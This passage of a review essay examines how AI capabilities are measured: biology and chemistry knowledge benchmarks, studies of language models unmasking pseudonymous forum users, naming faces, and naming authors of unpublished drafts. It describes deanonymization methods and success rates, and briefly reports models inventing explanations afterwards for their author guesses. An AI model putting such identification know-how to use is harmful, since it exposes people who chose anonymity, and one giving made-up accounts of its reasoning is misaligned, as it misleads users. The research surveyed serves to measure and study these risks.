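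Removing texts from the training data stops a model from supplying their contents from memory, but a search tool can make that information available again. O'Brien and colleagues add that a model with a search tool probably offers limited uplift in such cases, since a person could run the same search without it. That seems right for a single fact in a single abstract, but it is less convincing for a fact that a layperson would not know to look for or would not recognize in a technical paper.

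The experiment also covered only small models. The unfiltered model got only 53 percent on WMDP, because the researchers stopped once their models had passed 50 percent and spent the rest of the budget on filtering. A much larger model learns more from passing mentions and can combine more of what it knows, so it might reconstruct some of the missing facts, and experiments on small models can't settle whether it would.

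### Twelve commercial models on one scale

Outsiders cannot remove the biology papers from a commercial model's training data and retrain it, so they have to rely on test scores for the models most people use. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, estimated how much biology and chemistry 12 of these models know. The study also measures whether models refuse harmful requests and how usable their answers are, but it tests knowledge separately.

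It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker on the same scale. Jin and colleagues use this formula for the probability that a model answers a question correctly:

P(correct) = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. The 0.25 is the chance of guessing right among four options, and it sets the minimum probability of a correct answer. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 62.5 percent chance of answering correctly. The chance is about 80 percent if its ability is one unit higher and about 45 percent if it is one unit lower.

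The difficulty comes from *p*, the share of the 12 models that answered the question correctly:

*b* = ln((1 − *p*) / (*p* − 0.25))

If nine of the 12 models get a question right, *p* is 0.75 and *b* is about −0.69. If only six do, *p* is 0.5 and *b* is about +0.69. A model with an ability of 0 should get 75 percent of the first kind of question right and 50 percent of the second. A computer tries different values of *θ* for each model and keeps the one that makes the model's pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. Finally, Jin and colleagues shift all the estimates by the same amount so that they average zero.

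Every model answered 3,773 questions, 1,938 in biology and 1,835 in chemistry. The table lists the models by their average ability in the two subjects. The last column gives their accuracy on the 304 questions about specific hazards.

| Model | Biology ability | Chemistry ability | Biology correct | Chemistry correct | Hazard questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +1.59 | +1.21 | 88.2% | 79.5% | 78.0% |
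| GPT-5.4 | +1.20 | +0.82 | 86.7% | 77.1% | 78.6% |
| Kimi K3 | +1.04 | +0.83 | 86.5% | 77.5% | 75.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.82 | +0.45 | 84.6% | 74.3% | 79.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.53 | +0.37 | 83.3% | 73.7% | 74.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.37 | +1.11 | 78.4% | 78.6% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.77 | −0.11 | 84.7% | 71.2% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.29 | +0.56 | 78.2% | 75.7% | 73.7% |
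| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.24 | +0.02 | 81.8% | 71.7% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4o | −1.77 | −0.45 | 68.9% | 67.2% | 69.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −1.22 | −1.20 | 72.1% | 62.7% | 60.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −2.05 | −4.09 | 66.6% | 44.0% | 53.6% |

The standard errors of the ability estimates range from 0.09 to 0.16, so GPT-5.5 clearly knows more than GPT-4o, but the difference between GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3 could be chance. Ranking the models by plain percentages instead of these estimates gives the same order in chemistry and almost the same order in biology.

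The scores measure hazardous knowledge less than the word "dangerous" in the paper's title suggests, because 3,469 of the 3,773 questions are prerequisite science by the researchers' count. The questions come from two public science benchmarks and Chinese college entrance exams; WMDP is not among the sources. Of the 304 questions on specific hazards, 265 are about chemistry and 39 are about biology. Eleven of the 12 models scored lower on these 304 questions than on the full set, by up to 7.3 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored highest, but the differences among the leaders are too small to be meaningful with so few questions.

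The ability scale also depends on the assumption that a model without any knowledge gets 25 percent. That can be far off, since three models got more than half of WMDP's biology questions right from the answer options alone. Jin and colleagues report no answer-only control for their own questions. If their answer options contain similar clues, the formula counts skill at spotting clues as knowledge of chemistry or biology.

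Blank replies can make a model's score understate its knowledge, because the study counts them as wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores seven points higher than its predecessor Opus 4.5 in chemistry but six points lower in biology, where it also falls behind DeepSeek-V3, a model about a year and a half older. A safety filter could explain the low biology score. In the study's separate test of refusals, three Claude Opus models gave blank replies in 68 to 79 percent of turns. If a filter had blocked one biology question in ten, a model able to answer 87 percent of the questions would have scored 78. The paper doesn't give the number of blank replies in the knowledge test, so the filter explanation remains a guess.

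Such filters mainly affect the questions most relevant to risk. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66 percent of high-risk biological prompts and answered 99 percent of the safe ones. A knowledge score from a public product can therefore be nearly accurate for school biology but much too low for hazardous biology.

Jin and colleagues kept none of their questions private and did not check whether any had been in the models' training data. Their percentages therefore cannot separate recall from reasoning. This matters mainly if someone treats the score as a sign of how a model would handle a new problem.

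### Questions from unpublished laboratory experience

Much of what a working biologist knows is not in papers. An experiment may fail because someone let the cells grow too long or misread a faint band on a gel, and biologists learn to spot such mistakes by making them. Several newer tests try to measure this tacit knowledge with questions that their makers keep private. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) divides the company's biology and chemistry tests into public ones, such as WMDP, and private ones, such as the Virology Capabilities Test.

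SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, developed the Virology Capabilities Test with outside partners. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. The virologists left out explicitly hazardous material. Many questions include an image, such as a photograph of a result that the test-taker must interpret.

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues introduced in 2025, is harder to answer by guessing than WMDP. Each question has a list of statements, and a test-taker gets the point only by marking all the true ones and none of the false ones. Five statements can be marked in 32 ways, so a random guess has a 1 in 32 chance of being right. Virologists who could search the web averaged about 22 percent, even on questions matched to their own specialities.

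The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) covers only the 107 of the test's 279 questions that don't need images. Experts scored 21.1 percent on these, and Beam's developers place their new language model among the highest-performing. The results don't apply to the full test, because reading an image of a failed experiment is a separate skill.

Beam's developers also used the related Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory methods for pathogens that biosecurity specialists selected because they might be used as weapons.

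A model could outscore the experts without being a better virologist. Each specialist knows one part of the field well, and techniques used in one laboratory may be unknown in the next, which is probably part of why experts do so badly on each other's questions. A model's training text covers the whole field. The test is also a written one, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that it covers relevant knowledge but not the ability to carry out a misuse from start to finish. Laboratory trials with novices come closer to measuring that ability.

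The test's makers keep the questions private to hold them out of training data. They also want the answers to come from experience and not from papers, but they can't guarantee that the underlying facts are unpublished. A problem that one virologist has never seen in print may still appear in a doctoral thesis, a supplier's help page or an online forum, and the training data may contain all three. A model's correct answer may therefore come from recall of the forum post or from reasoning about cells and viruses. When experts search the web and still fail, this shows that the answer is hard to find, but it could still be in the training data.

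The questions also become less secret with use. To test a closed model, testers have to send the questions to the company that operates it, and under the strict rule that Sculley and colleagues propose, the test would then count as leaked. Companies can promise not to train on the questions, but outsiders cannot easily check whether they keep that promise.

OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench goes further in keeping published procedures out. The company described it in the August 2025 system card for GPT-5, a report on the model's tests. Scientists with doctorates in fields such as virology and genetics wrote down procedures they had used in the laboratory. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several of its steps substantially. They wrote questions about subtle errors or missing details that would make the experiment fail. The test has 52 procedures with three questions each.

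The changed steps make item memorization unlikely. A model that has memorized the published procedure might notice that a step differs, but the difference may be one of the author's deliberate improvements rather than the error. Test-takers write short answers, so they cannot guess by comparing options or picking the longest one. The test is partly open-book because the model is given the faulty procedure, but the model must supply the general knowledge of why a step matters and reason from a symptom back to its cause. Both can come from textbooks, so a good score would be evidence that the model can apply world knowledge to a procedure it has not seen, and weaker evidence that it has the hands-on experience of the person who wrote the question.

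Twelve other scientists with doctorates took the test to provide a human baseline. OpenAI set its reference mark at 36.4 percent, the group's 80th-percentile score. With only 12 people, that score depends on two or three individuals, and a different dozen could have moved it by several points. The 156 questions also provide less evidence than 156 independent questions would, since a model that misunderstands one procedure may get all three questions about it wrong.

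## Linking anonymous accounts to real people

Many people write online under a pseudonym to hide their identity from an employer, a relative or a government. Deanonymization means working out who they are. It used to require either structured data, such as lists of film ratings, or hours of work by an investigator. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do it from ordinary posts.

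### Testing without exposing anyone

To score a model, a tester has to know the right answer. For a truly anonymous account, finding it means identifying someone who chose to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues mostly avoid this by using two kinds of test data.

For some tests, the researchers made identifiable accounts look anonymous. They collected users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, whose public bios linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model then removed names, web addresses, account handles and anything else that directly identified the owner, but left in employers, places, interests and the names of colleagues. This sample is biased because people who link a forum account to their CV have little reason to watch what they post, so they probably give away more than someone who is hiding. The score also depends on which details are left in, since a careful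 pseudonymous writer would not name colleagues.

For other tests, the researchers split one person's Reddit posts into two profiles and asked the system to match them. The correct match is certain, and nobody learns a real name. In one version, they split each person's comments by date and discarded a year of comments from the middle, so that the system could not match the profiles through remarks about the same news event. These tests are biased because both halves come from someone writing under a single name, with no reason to sound different. Someone with a secret second account may avoid discussing the same topics on both accounts. The split also favours heavy posters, because each half needed at least 100 comments.

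In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent 40 search histories from the logs that AOL released in 2006 without users' names. The agent named ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. They report only this count because a percentage would be misleading when nobody knows how many of the 40 could have been identified at all. Their method still unmasks people without their consent. *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news report by 爱范儿, describes a study that avoided this problem by using volunteers. About 140 people let an AI agent compile files on them, and the 89 who read their own file rated its accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average. However, people who volunteer for such a study may have less to hide than most.

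### Forum users and interviewed scientists

Lermen and colleagues' agent, using web search, correctly named 226 of 338 Hacker News users, a hit rate of 67 percent. It named the wrong person 25 times and gave no name 86 times. (These figures add up to 337, and the paper does not explain the missing case.) When the agent gave a name, it was right 226 out of 251 times, a precision of 90 percent.

In two smaller tests on Reddit, the agent's results depended heavily on whom it was trying to identify. It named 13 of 25 people who had posted in academic forums, with five wrong names, and 9 of 36 who had posted in a software careers forum, with one wrong name. Lermen and colleagues suggest that many of the career posts were too generic to point to one person once the direct identifiers were gone.

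The researchers also tried to identify people who really were anonymous. Anthropic, an AI company, had published 125 interviews with scientists about their use of AI, with some identifying details removed. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, had already examined 24 of these interviews and linked six to specific scientific works. Lermen and colleagues chose 33 interviews in which scientists discussed their past research. Their agent named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. In the other two cases, the interview contradicted something in the named scientist's profile.

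Nobody outside Anthropic can fully check those nine. The researchers could rule out a name that clashed with the interview, but a name that fits may still belong to someone else in the same laboratory. The match rate also depends on which interviews are counted, since nine is 27 percent of 33 but only 7 percent of 125. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) later examined all 1,250 interviews in the collection, most of them with people who were not scientists, and counted 43 matches, or 3.4 percent. They accepted a match if the same name came up in at least three of four runs, which filters out random guesses but not mistakes that the model repeats.

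### Finding one account among 89,000

An agent with web search may succeed because of the search engine. To see what the language model contributes, Lermen and colleagues set a task without web access. The system got a summary of a person's LinkedIn profile and had to find that person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. They ran the task for 987 people, all of whom had an account in the pool.

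The simpler version uses software to pick the account with the most similar summary. The fuller version uses a language model to compare the accounts on a shortlist and give a confidence rating. Either system can give no answer when confidence is low. A stricter threshold for answering raises precision but lowers the hit rate, so the researchers report the hit rate at fixed levels of precision.

| Method | Hit rate at 90% precision | At 98% precision | At 99% precision |
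|---|---|---|---|
| Older statistical method | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Similarity alone | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| Model compares candidates, low reasoning effort | 55.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
| Model compares candidates, high reasoning effort | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

The rise from 4.4 to 45.1 percent at 99 percent precision is the paper's most striking result, but it depends on very few errors. A hit rate of 4.4 percent is 43 people, and one mistake among 44 answers would put precision below 99 percent, so the similarity method has to stop just before its first mistake. The fuller system finds 445 people and can make four mistakes and stay above that threshold. One or two errors could change either figure a lot, and the paper elsewhere gives 33.0 percent instead of 45.1 for what seems to be the same test. At 90 percent precision, comparing candidates doubles the hit rate, which is still a large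 effect and is safer to quote because the scores there depend on many more errors.

The split Reddit profiles gave similar results. When the researchers split people's comments by date, their best system matched 67 percent of 5,000 people at 90 percent precision, from a pool of 10,000 candidates. In another test, they separated people's comments in Reddit's main film forum from those in smaller ones, and let the system use only opinions of films. It matched 8.5 percent of people overall, but 48 percent of those who had discussed at least ten of the same films in both places.

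### False accusations when matches are rare

In the closed tasks described so far, everyone the system looked for was in the pool. A real searcher usually doesn't know whether this is true. Most of a forum's users may have no public profile to match, and someone trying to unmask them could accuse a stranger in each of those cases.

Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this. Let *π* be the share of targets who have a true match in the pool. Let *h* be the hit rate, *m* the share of matchable targets for whom the system picks the wrong person, and *f* the share of unmatchable targets for whom it picks anyone at all. Then

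precision = *πh* / (*πh* + *πm* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

The numerator counts correct identifications, and the denominator counts all identifications. When *π* is small, the last term dominates, because almost everyone is unmatchable and *f*, even if tiny, applies to all of them.

The following figures are invented to show the effect. Suppose a system searches for 100,000 people with a hit rate of 40 percent. It picks the wrong person for 1 percent of matchable targets and wrongly names someone for 0.5 percent of unmatchable ones.

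| Targets with a true match (invented) | Correct names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40,000 | 1,000 | 97.6% |
| 10% | 4,000 | 550 | 87.9% |
| 1% | 400 | 505 | 44.2% |
| 0.1% | 40 | about 500 | 7.4% |
| 0.01% | 4 | about 500 | 0.8% |

The system is equally good in every row, but a person it names is almost certainly the right one in the first row and almost certainly the wrong one in the last. A precision of 90 percent in a test where everyone has a match is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust a name in a search where hardly anyone has a match.

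Lermen and colleagues expect identification to work better. They estimate that their system would find at least 9 percent of matchable people at 90 percent precision even if only one target in 10,000 had a match. A million targets would then include 100 matchable people. If the system found nine of them, it could make only one wrong match among the million targets and keep its precision at 90 percent.

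The researchers measured false accusations on 5,000 unmatchable people. A single error would correspond to 200 per million, so the estimate works only if the system made no errors at the chosen threshold. But a system with no errors in 5,000 attempts could easily have a true error rate of up to about 6 in 10,000, which would mean 600 wrong accusations per million and a precision of 1.5 percent. The researchers would need millions of unmatchable test profiles to distinguish that error rate from the estimated one.

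The same problem affects the researchers' argument that their test data may inflate the hit rate but not the rate of wrong guesses. They see no reason why a well-calibrated system should guess wrongly more often about an average profile than about a test profile. They may be right about *f*, but precision, which is what matters to someone falsely named, still falls as matches become rarer.

### Could the models have remembered the answers?

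In one paragraph on contamination, Lermen and colleagues say they suspect that most models' training data includes Hacker News and Reddit, and acknowledge that outsiders cannot easily separate memory from reasoning when companies keep that data secret. They give three reasons why this should not change their conclusion much. More reasoning effort substantially improved the results, so memorization alone cannot explain them. LinkedIn profiles are probably not in the training data. Even if memorization helped, the threat to privacy would be no smaller, except on platforms missing from the training data.

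The evidence from varying reasoning effort is mixed. On the film forums, high effort raised the hit rate at 90 percent precision from 5.2 to 8.5 percent. On the LinkedIn task, it made almost no difference at that precision (54.2 against 55.0 percent) and helped only at a stricter threshold. Extra effort might also help a model retrieve or check a remembered name, so an improvement doesn't rule out recall.

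The point about LinkedIn is weaker than it looks, because the researchers identified the Hacker News users from LinkedIn links in those users' Hacker News bios. The connection between account and person was therefore published on a site that is probably in the training data, and removing the link from the test profile does not remove it from what a model has already learned. The facts in a LinkedIn profile also tend to appear elsewhere, such as on company pages. LinkedIn has no bearing on the split Reddit profiles, where both halves come from a site that the researchers suspect is in the data. However, the models worked from summaries, which makes it harder to recognize a stored comment by its wording.

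The claim about harm is right only for some kinds of memory. If a model remembers who runs a small laboratory in Oslo that studies one rare fish, it can use that fact to unmask an anonymous post by the laboratory's head, and it makes no difference to the victim that the model remembered it. But a model might also have memorized the link between a forum account and a name. That would raise its score on people who published the link without helping it identify people who never did, who are the ones identification would harm. The test would then overstate the danger. Testers could check for this by using people who first linked their accounts after the model's training cutoff.

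Some tests give a model little chance to recall a person. Netflix once released film ratings with the users' names removed. Ko and colleagues took a few of one user's ratings, randomly altered some of the scores and dates, and asked a model to find that user among 1,000. Given only two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 79 percent of the time and Claude 4.5 succeeded 53 percent of the time, compared with 56 to 60 percent for an older method designed for the task. GPT-5 can evidently match records well without a name to recall, but matching ratings is a much narrower task than working out who wrote a set of posts.

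The most direct evidence that recall matters comes from Wen and Li. They used a language model to write 822 fictional interviews based on public facts about real people, so they knew whom each interview described. All of these people had introduced themselves and answered questions publicly on Reddit. Wen and Li then switched off web search and asked several models to name the people.

With search, the best models named 47 to 48 percent of the people. Without search, three models whose weights anyone can download (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash) named between 15 and 28 percent. The older GPT-4.1 Mini named 2.8 percent.

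Wen and Li also looked at when each name first appeared. In 184 interviews, Kimi K3 searched for the right name before any search result could have supplied it. When the researchers repeated those interviews without search, the model still named 81 percent of the people, compared with 25 percent of those whose names had first appeared in search results. So Kimi K3 often used the web to confirm a name it had already guessed.

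The interviews were new, so no model could have memorized them. The models must have recognized the people from a description, using world knowledge about them and probably some reasoning. The share of people identified would very likely be lower for ordinary pseudonymous writers, because journalists, film-makers and heads of companies made up over 40 percent of the sample, and many of them are better known than a typical forum user.

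### Court rulings and Wikipedia pages

An older study, *Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023), tested whether models could name people they had learned little about. The team worked with Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court, which publishes its rulings without the names of the people involved. The court knows the names and agreed to check a limited number of guesses, which is another way to get ground truth.

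Across 7,673 rulings from 2019, the models identified one person. They did much better on Wikipedia biographies with the name blanked out, even allowing for generous scoring: GPT-4 scored 71 percent and GPT-3.5 scored 52 percent. A model could make five guesses and needed only part of the name, so "Max Orwell" would count for George Orwell.

The obvious explanation is that training data contains a lot of text about people with long Wikipedia pages and little about most people in court cases. Exact wording seems to have mattered less. When the researchers paraphrased the biographies, the average score of five smaller models fell only from 35 to 33 percent. When they gave the models the same number of sentences instead of the same number of characters, it fell from 33 to 28 percent.

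But the two tests differed in other ways. Most of the models tested on the rulings were small and trained on legal text or news. GPT-4 was given only the 50 rulings on which other models had made the most plausible guesses, and it declined to guess, perhaps because OpenAI had trained it to protect privacy. Court staff had also edited the rulings to prevent identification, while the Wikipedia pages were missing little more than the name. GPT-4's result is therefore poor evidence that it could not have identified anyone in a ruling.

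A small open-book test supports the idea that the models lacked facts. Nyffenegger and colleagues had used newspaper articles to identify by hand the people in seven of the rulings. No model could name any of the seven from memory. When a search system supplied passages from a collection of news articles, GPT-4 identified five and GPT-3.5 four, although each model gave a full name for only one person. The models usually had to combine details from several articles. Seven hand-picked cases can't give a reliable success rate, and both models are long out of date. But the experiment shows that a model may be able to identify someone it cannot name from memory once it has access to news articles.

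### Privacy harm without memorized text

Removing someone's data from the training set would not have protected those seven people. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, argue that research on privacy and AI has concentrated too much on models that repeat their training data word for word. They describe four other ways in which personal information gets out:

- People's chats with an AI service can leak, or the company can use them in ways that people did not knowingly accept.
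- An AI agent with access to private files can pass their contents on.
- A model can infer something that nobody stated, such as a home town from a few casual remarks.
- A model with web search can gather scattered public facts about one person. In one example, it found the name of someone's cat, a common answer to password-recovery questions.

Mireshghallah and Li sorted 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 by the problem they addressed. Leaks of training data accounted for 48.4 percent, exposure of chats for 43.6 percent, inference for 5.8 percent and the gathering of public facts for only 0.2 percent. The early papers came out before models could infer much from ordinary text or search the web, so the comparison is a little unfair to the field. The count also does not measure how much harm each problem does, so it cannot show by itself that researchers divided their attention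 badly.

The deanonymization results support their main point, since the agents did much of the identifying by searching and comparing. But recall is still part of the danger, in a form that people often overlook when they call it "memorization". Kimi K3 named people from newly written interviews without searching, and it did not need to repeat any sentence from its training data to do so, so a check for word-for-word leaks would not have caught it.

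## Naming a person from a face or from unpublished prose

A face doesn't reveal a name, so a model given only a photograph, with no caption, name badge or search tool, can name the person only if its training linked that face to a name. Prose doesn't contain its author's name either, but in 2026 several writers found that Claude could name them from drafts they had never published. A test is still fair if the tester keeps the photograph or draft out of the training data, but if the tester also removes all information about the person, the model can't connect the face or the prose to a name.

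### Naming, matching and describing a face

A model can judge whether a passport photo and a holiday snap show the same woman by comparing the two pictures, even if it has never encountered her. It can also guess her age without knowing who she is. Testers can measure both abilities with strangers or invented people. Such people would be no use for testing whether a model can name faces, because it should score about zero on people missing from its training data, however many other faces it can name.

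*Does CLIP Know My Face?* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2022) reports an early controlled test of naming people from photos. CLIP is a model trained on captioned pictures from the web. It scores how well a caption fits a picture, rather than writing answers. A tester can therefore give it a picture of a person with many captions, each reading "a photo of" followed by a different name, and see which name scores highest.

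For each person, the researchers used up to 30 photographs and a list of 1,000 names that included the right one. They tried 21 wordings of the caption. For each wording, they took the name the model chose most often across the photographs, and counted the person as known if at least one wording produced the right name. A random guess on a single photograph would be right one time in 1,000.

The researchers also controlled what the models were trained on. To 2.8 million captioned pictures, they added named pictures of 100 actors, with between one and 75 pictures per actor, and they left out 100 other actors. With 75 pictures per actor, the models named more than 95 percent of the actors correctly, compared with fewer than 2 percent of those left out of training. With ten pictures, they named about two in three correctly. With a single picture, one model reached 25 percent. It had to choose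 the right name across up to 30 photographs, so it had probably learned something about the face and not just stored one picture.

Hintersdorf and colleagues also tested larger models that others had trained on 400 million pictures. These models recognized at least 69 percent of 144 actors who each appeared fewer than 300 times in that data. They had no false alarms on people absent from the data, but only eight such people were available to test, because public figures are hard to keep out of web-scale training data. The researchers had found all 507 celebrities in the data, and only eight of the 18 European actors they had picked for being obscure in English were missing.

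The experiment was designed to test whether a person's pictures had been used for training, so whoever runs it already knows the name. A stalker with one photograph and no list of names has a much harder task. The people tested were also public figures, and CLIP is an old model. But the results show that a model can learn to name someone from very few pictures.

A model that cannot name a face from memory could still match it against a labelled collection, which would be the open-book version of the task. A closed-book test does not measure that danger. Hintersdorf and colleagues mention Clearview AI, a company that has collected billions of face pictures from the web for software it offers to police forces and others.

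### Linking pictures of invented people

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) made up 40 people for *MultiPriv*. Each has ten pictures and a written description, with details such as a face, a fingerprint, an address and travel records. Some questions ask whether two pictures belong to the same person. Others require several steps, such as linking a face to a place and then the place to an identity. The researchers tested more than 50 models in English and Chinese. The best, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, scored 0.87 out of 1 on these reasoning tasks.

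They conclude that reasoning, more than perception, drives the risk to privacy. Qwen3-VL-32B scored only 0.38 on the perception tasks, which include reading a number off a card and marking where a face is. But the reasoning and perception tasks have different questions and scoring rules, and the perception score includes drawing accurate boxes around details, so the gap between the scores doesn't show which ability matters more for identifying someone.

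Changing the prompt gives better evidence that reasoning helps. When Sun and colleagues told models to list the relevant details, link them and then infer the answer, Llama 4's score rose from 0.85 to 0.91 and Qwen3-VL's from 0.86 to 0.93. Both models were already good at the task without these instructions.

The conclusion also doesn't apply to recall. The 40 people don't exist, so no model can remember their names, and the test itself supplies the evidence that links them. MultiPriv is a reasonable test of whether a model could assemble a file on a stranger from a set of pictures, but it would not detect a model's ability to name thousands of real people from their faces.

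### When a low score is a refusal

Many models refuse to identify people. MultiPriv counts refusals as failures in its main score, but for some models it also reports accuracy on only the questions they answered.

| Model | Score on all questions | Score on answered questions | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 0.87 | 0.88 | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.83 | 0.87 | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.92 | 39% |
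| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 45% |

GPT-5 looks about half as capable as Qwen3-VL on the main score, but it was at least as accurate when it answered. The second column of scores may overstate GPT-5's ability somewhat, since the questions it refused could have been harder.

GPT-5 also refused more when it reasoned more. Its refusals rose from 30 percent at low effort to 68 percent at high effort, and its score fell from 0.50 to 0.10. Sun and colleagues attribute this to greater awareness of privacy. That is probably part of the explanation, but if the refusals were spread evenly over the tasks, GPT-5 got only about a third of the remaining questions right, so refusals alone can't explain the low score.

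Company policy can hide what a model knows about real faces. OpenAI's *GPTV System Card*, about a 2023 model, treats identifying people as a risk to be tested separately. OpenAI used pictures of celebrities, members of Congress, and "semi-private" and private people. It described the model's refusals about people as a "fairly broad but imperfect" safeguard. *Contextual identity laundering* quotes Anthropic's guidance, under which Claude refuses any request to name someone in a picture.

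Other developers have been less strict. A test on the blog minimaxir (2025) compared how readily several models name public figures from pictures, and the post suggested that the differences come from later training on human feedback. That training can change whether a model gives a name without removing the link between name and face, so a low score is weak evidence that the link is missing.

### Drafts that nobody had published

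In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (April 2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper described a test of Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had just released. She pasted in 125 words from her unpublished column about a Ukrainian television series and asked who had written them. The model named her. It also named her as the author of four other unpublished texts, while ChatGPT and Gemini did worse.

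| Unpublished text | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political column | Piper | Matthew Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| Report on a pupil's progress | Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | Piper | Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel | Piper | K.J. Parker | Not reported |
| College application essay, 15 years old | Piper | Piper | Not reported |

Most of the wrong guesses are well-known writers. SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026) quotes Piper as saying that models "generally give flattering wrong answers".

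To check whether Claude was getting the name from Piper's account, Piper used a private mode with memory switched off, had a friend repeat the test on another computer, and ran it through the API, the interface for programmers. All gave the same result. Account details can affect such tests. At first, a reader who tried Piper's text got the names of writers listed in the reader's saved preferences. After deleting the list, the reader got Piper's name every time.

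Others soon repeated the experiment with their own writing. The columnist Megan McArdle's trial appeared in the *Washington Post*, according to FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026), and Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* quotes McArdle on it. Opus 4.7 needed 1,441 words of an unpublished romance novel from almost 20 years earlier to name McArdle, and 1,132 words of a more recent science fiction novel. It needed only 124 words of a eulogy, even though McArdle had removed some of the more specific biographical details.

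McArdle and Piper are prominent journalists, but *Claude knows who you are* is by Stevens, a self-described "minor" internet writer. Opus 4.7 named Stevens from a new description of a jiu-jitsu move. Stevens had hardly ever written about the sport online, so the topic can't have helped the model much. However, the prompt also included a paragraph of Stevens's own prose around the description and a statement that the model had identified this writer before. Stevens reports that the model failed when given only that paragraph.

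In *Automated Deanonymization is Here*, the blogger jefftk (2026) found that ChatGPT and Gemini, as well as Claude Opus 4.7, recognized the author of three short unpublished passages. None of them recognized the author of four college application drafts from 2003.

The text in all these trials was new to the model, but its training data probably included a great deal of Piper's published work, so it could compare the draft with what it had learned about Piper's style and interests. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports a replication in which Tom Chivers used a passage from a book published in 2019, which may well have been in the training data.

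Piper also gave Claude texts by friends who had published little under their own names, and it could not identify the writers. When given one friend's messages from a private chat group, it named two of that friend's close friends in the group, including Piper. Piper attributes this to friends picking up each other's habits of style. If that's right, a model may be able to identify an unknown writer's social circle even when it can't name the writer.

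### Lucky guesses and default names

A few striking successes can't establish how often a model succeeds. If a thousand people try the experiment and it works for ten, those ten are the most likely to write about it. Several people who tried the same prompts online got refusals or wrong names. Results could also vary from day to day for no clear reason. One writer reported that a prompt worked about 90 percent of the time one day and 15 percent the next.

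Some names may also be default guesses. One blogger gave Claude his most-read post, and Claude confidently credited it to Piper. Another person found that an earlier Claude model attributed most of his forum comments to one of two famous bloggers. A model that answers "Piper" for every thoughtful essay about politics and technology will be right whenever Piper runs the test, just as a model that answers "Seoul" for every Korean street does well on pictures of Seoul. None of the trials measured how often models credited Piper with other people's writing.

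A reader of Piper's article suggested a more specific version of this. Piper had given such tests to earlier models, so Opus 4.7 may have learned from its training data that Piper asks AI models to guess authors. That would fit the wrong guess about the friend's messages, but it wouldn't easily explain why the model named Stevens.

The content of a text can also reveal its author. The college essay was about competitive debating, a hobby Piper had written about publicly, and Piper acknowledges this clue. The models' explanations don't establish which clues they used. Claude justified one correct answer by claiming that effective altruists, a community Piper has written about, famously love a certain wartime comedy. Piper thinks this is untrue and that the models invent such reasons afterwards.

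Sceptics in these discussions asked for a test that counts failures and includes at least dozens of writers, some of them obscure. The trials also showed why the text must be new and why the model should have neither web search nor information about the account. In December 2026, a much larger study met most of these conditions.

### Fifteen thousand anonymous reviews

In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) used 15,136 anonymous peer reviews of papers submitted to the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever become public. One member of the team had access to them because he had helped to run the conference, and he carried out the experiments himself so that his colleagues would not see the reviews.

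The models got one review at a time, with no web access, list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, named the right reviewer for 55 percent of the reviews. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 49 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 38 percent, GPT-6.1 Sol 22 percent and the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5 percent. There were 3,342 reviewers, so guessing a few famous names could not have produced the higher scores.

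These results make it very hard to dismiss the April trials as luck. But ICML reviewers are unusual because nearly all of them publish research under their own names, and a review of a technical paper reveals the reviewer's speciality. When the researchers gave Fable 5.2 the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers to choose from, it correctly named the reviewer for 76 percent of a sample of 2,000 reviews. It could have reached at most 84 percent, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list.

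The study also used texts that appeared online after 22 September 2026. Fable 5.2 named the account behind 31 percent of 1,258 Reddit comments. The rate rose sharply with the person's activity, from 2 percent for accounts with no other activity in that part of Reddit over the past year to 13 percent for those with up to 50 posts or comments there and 69 percent for those with more than 500. Short stories followed the same pattern. The model named the writer of 4 percent of stories by people without a profile on the book-rating site Goodreads, and of every story by people with more than 10,000 ratings.

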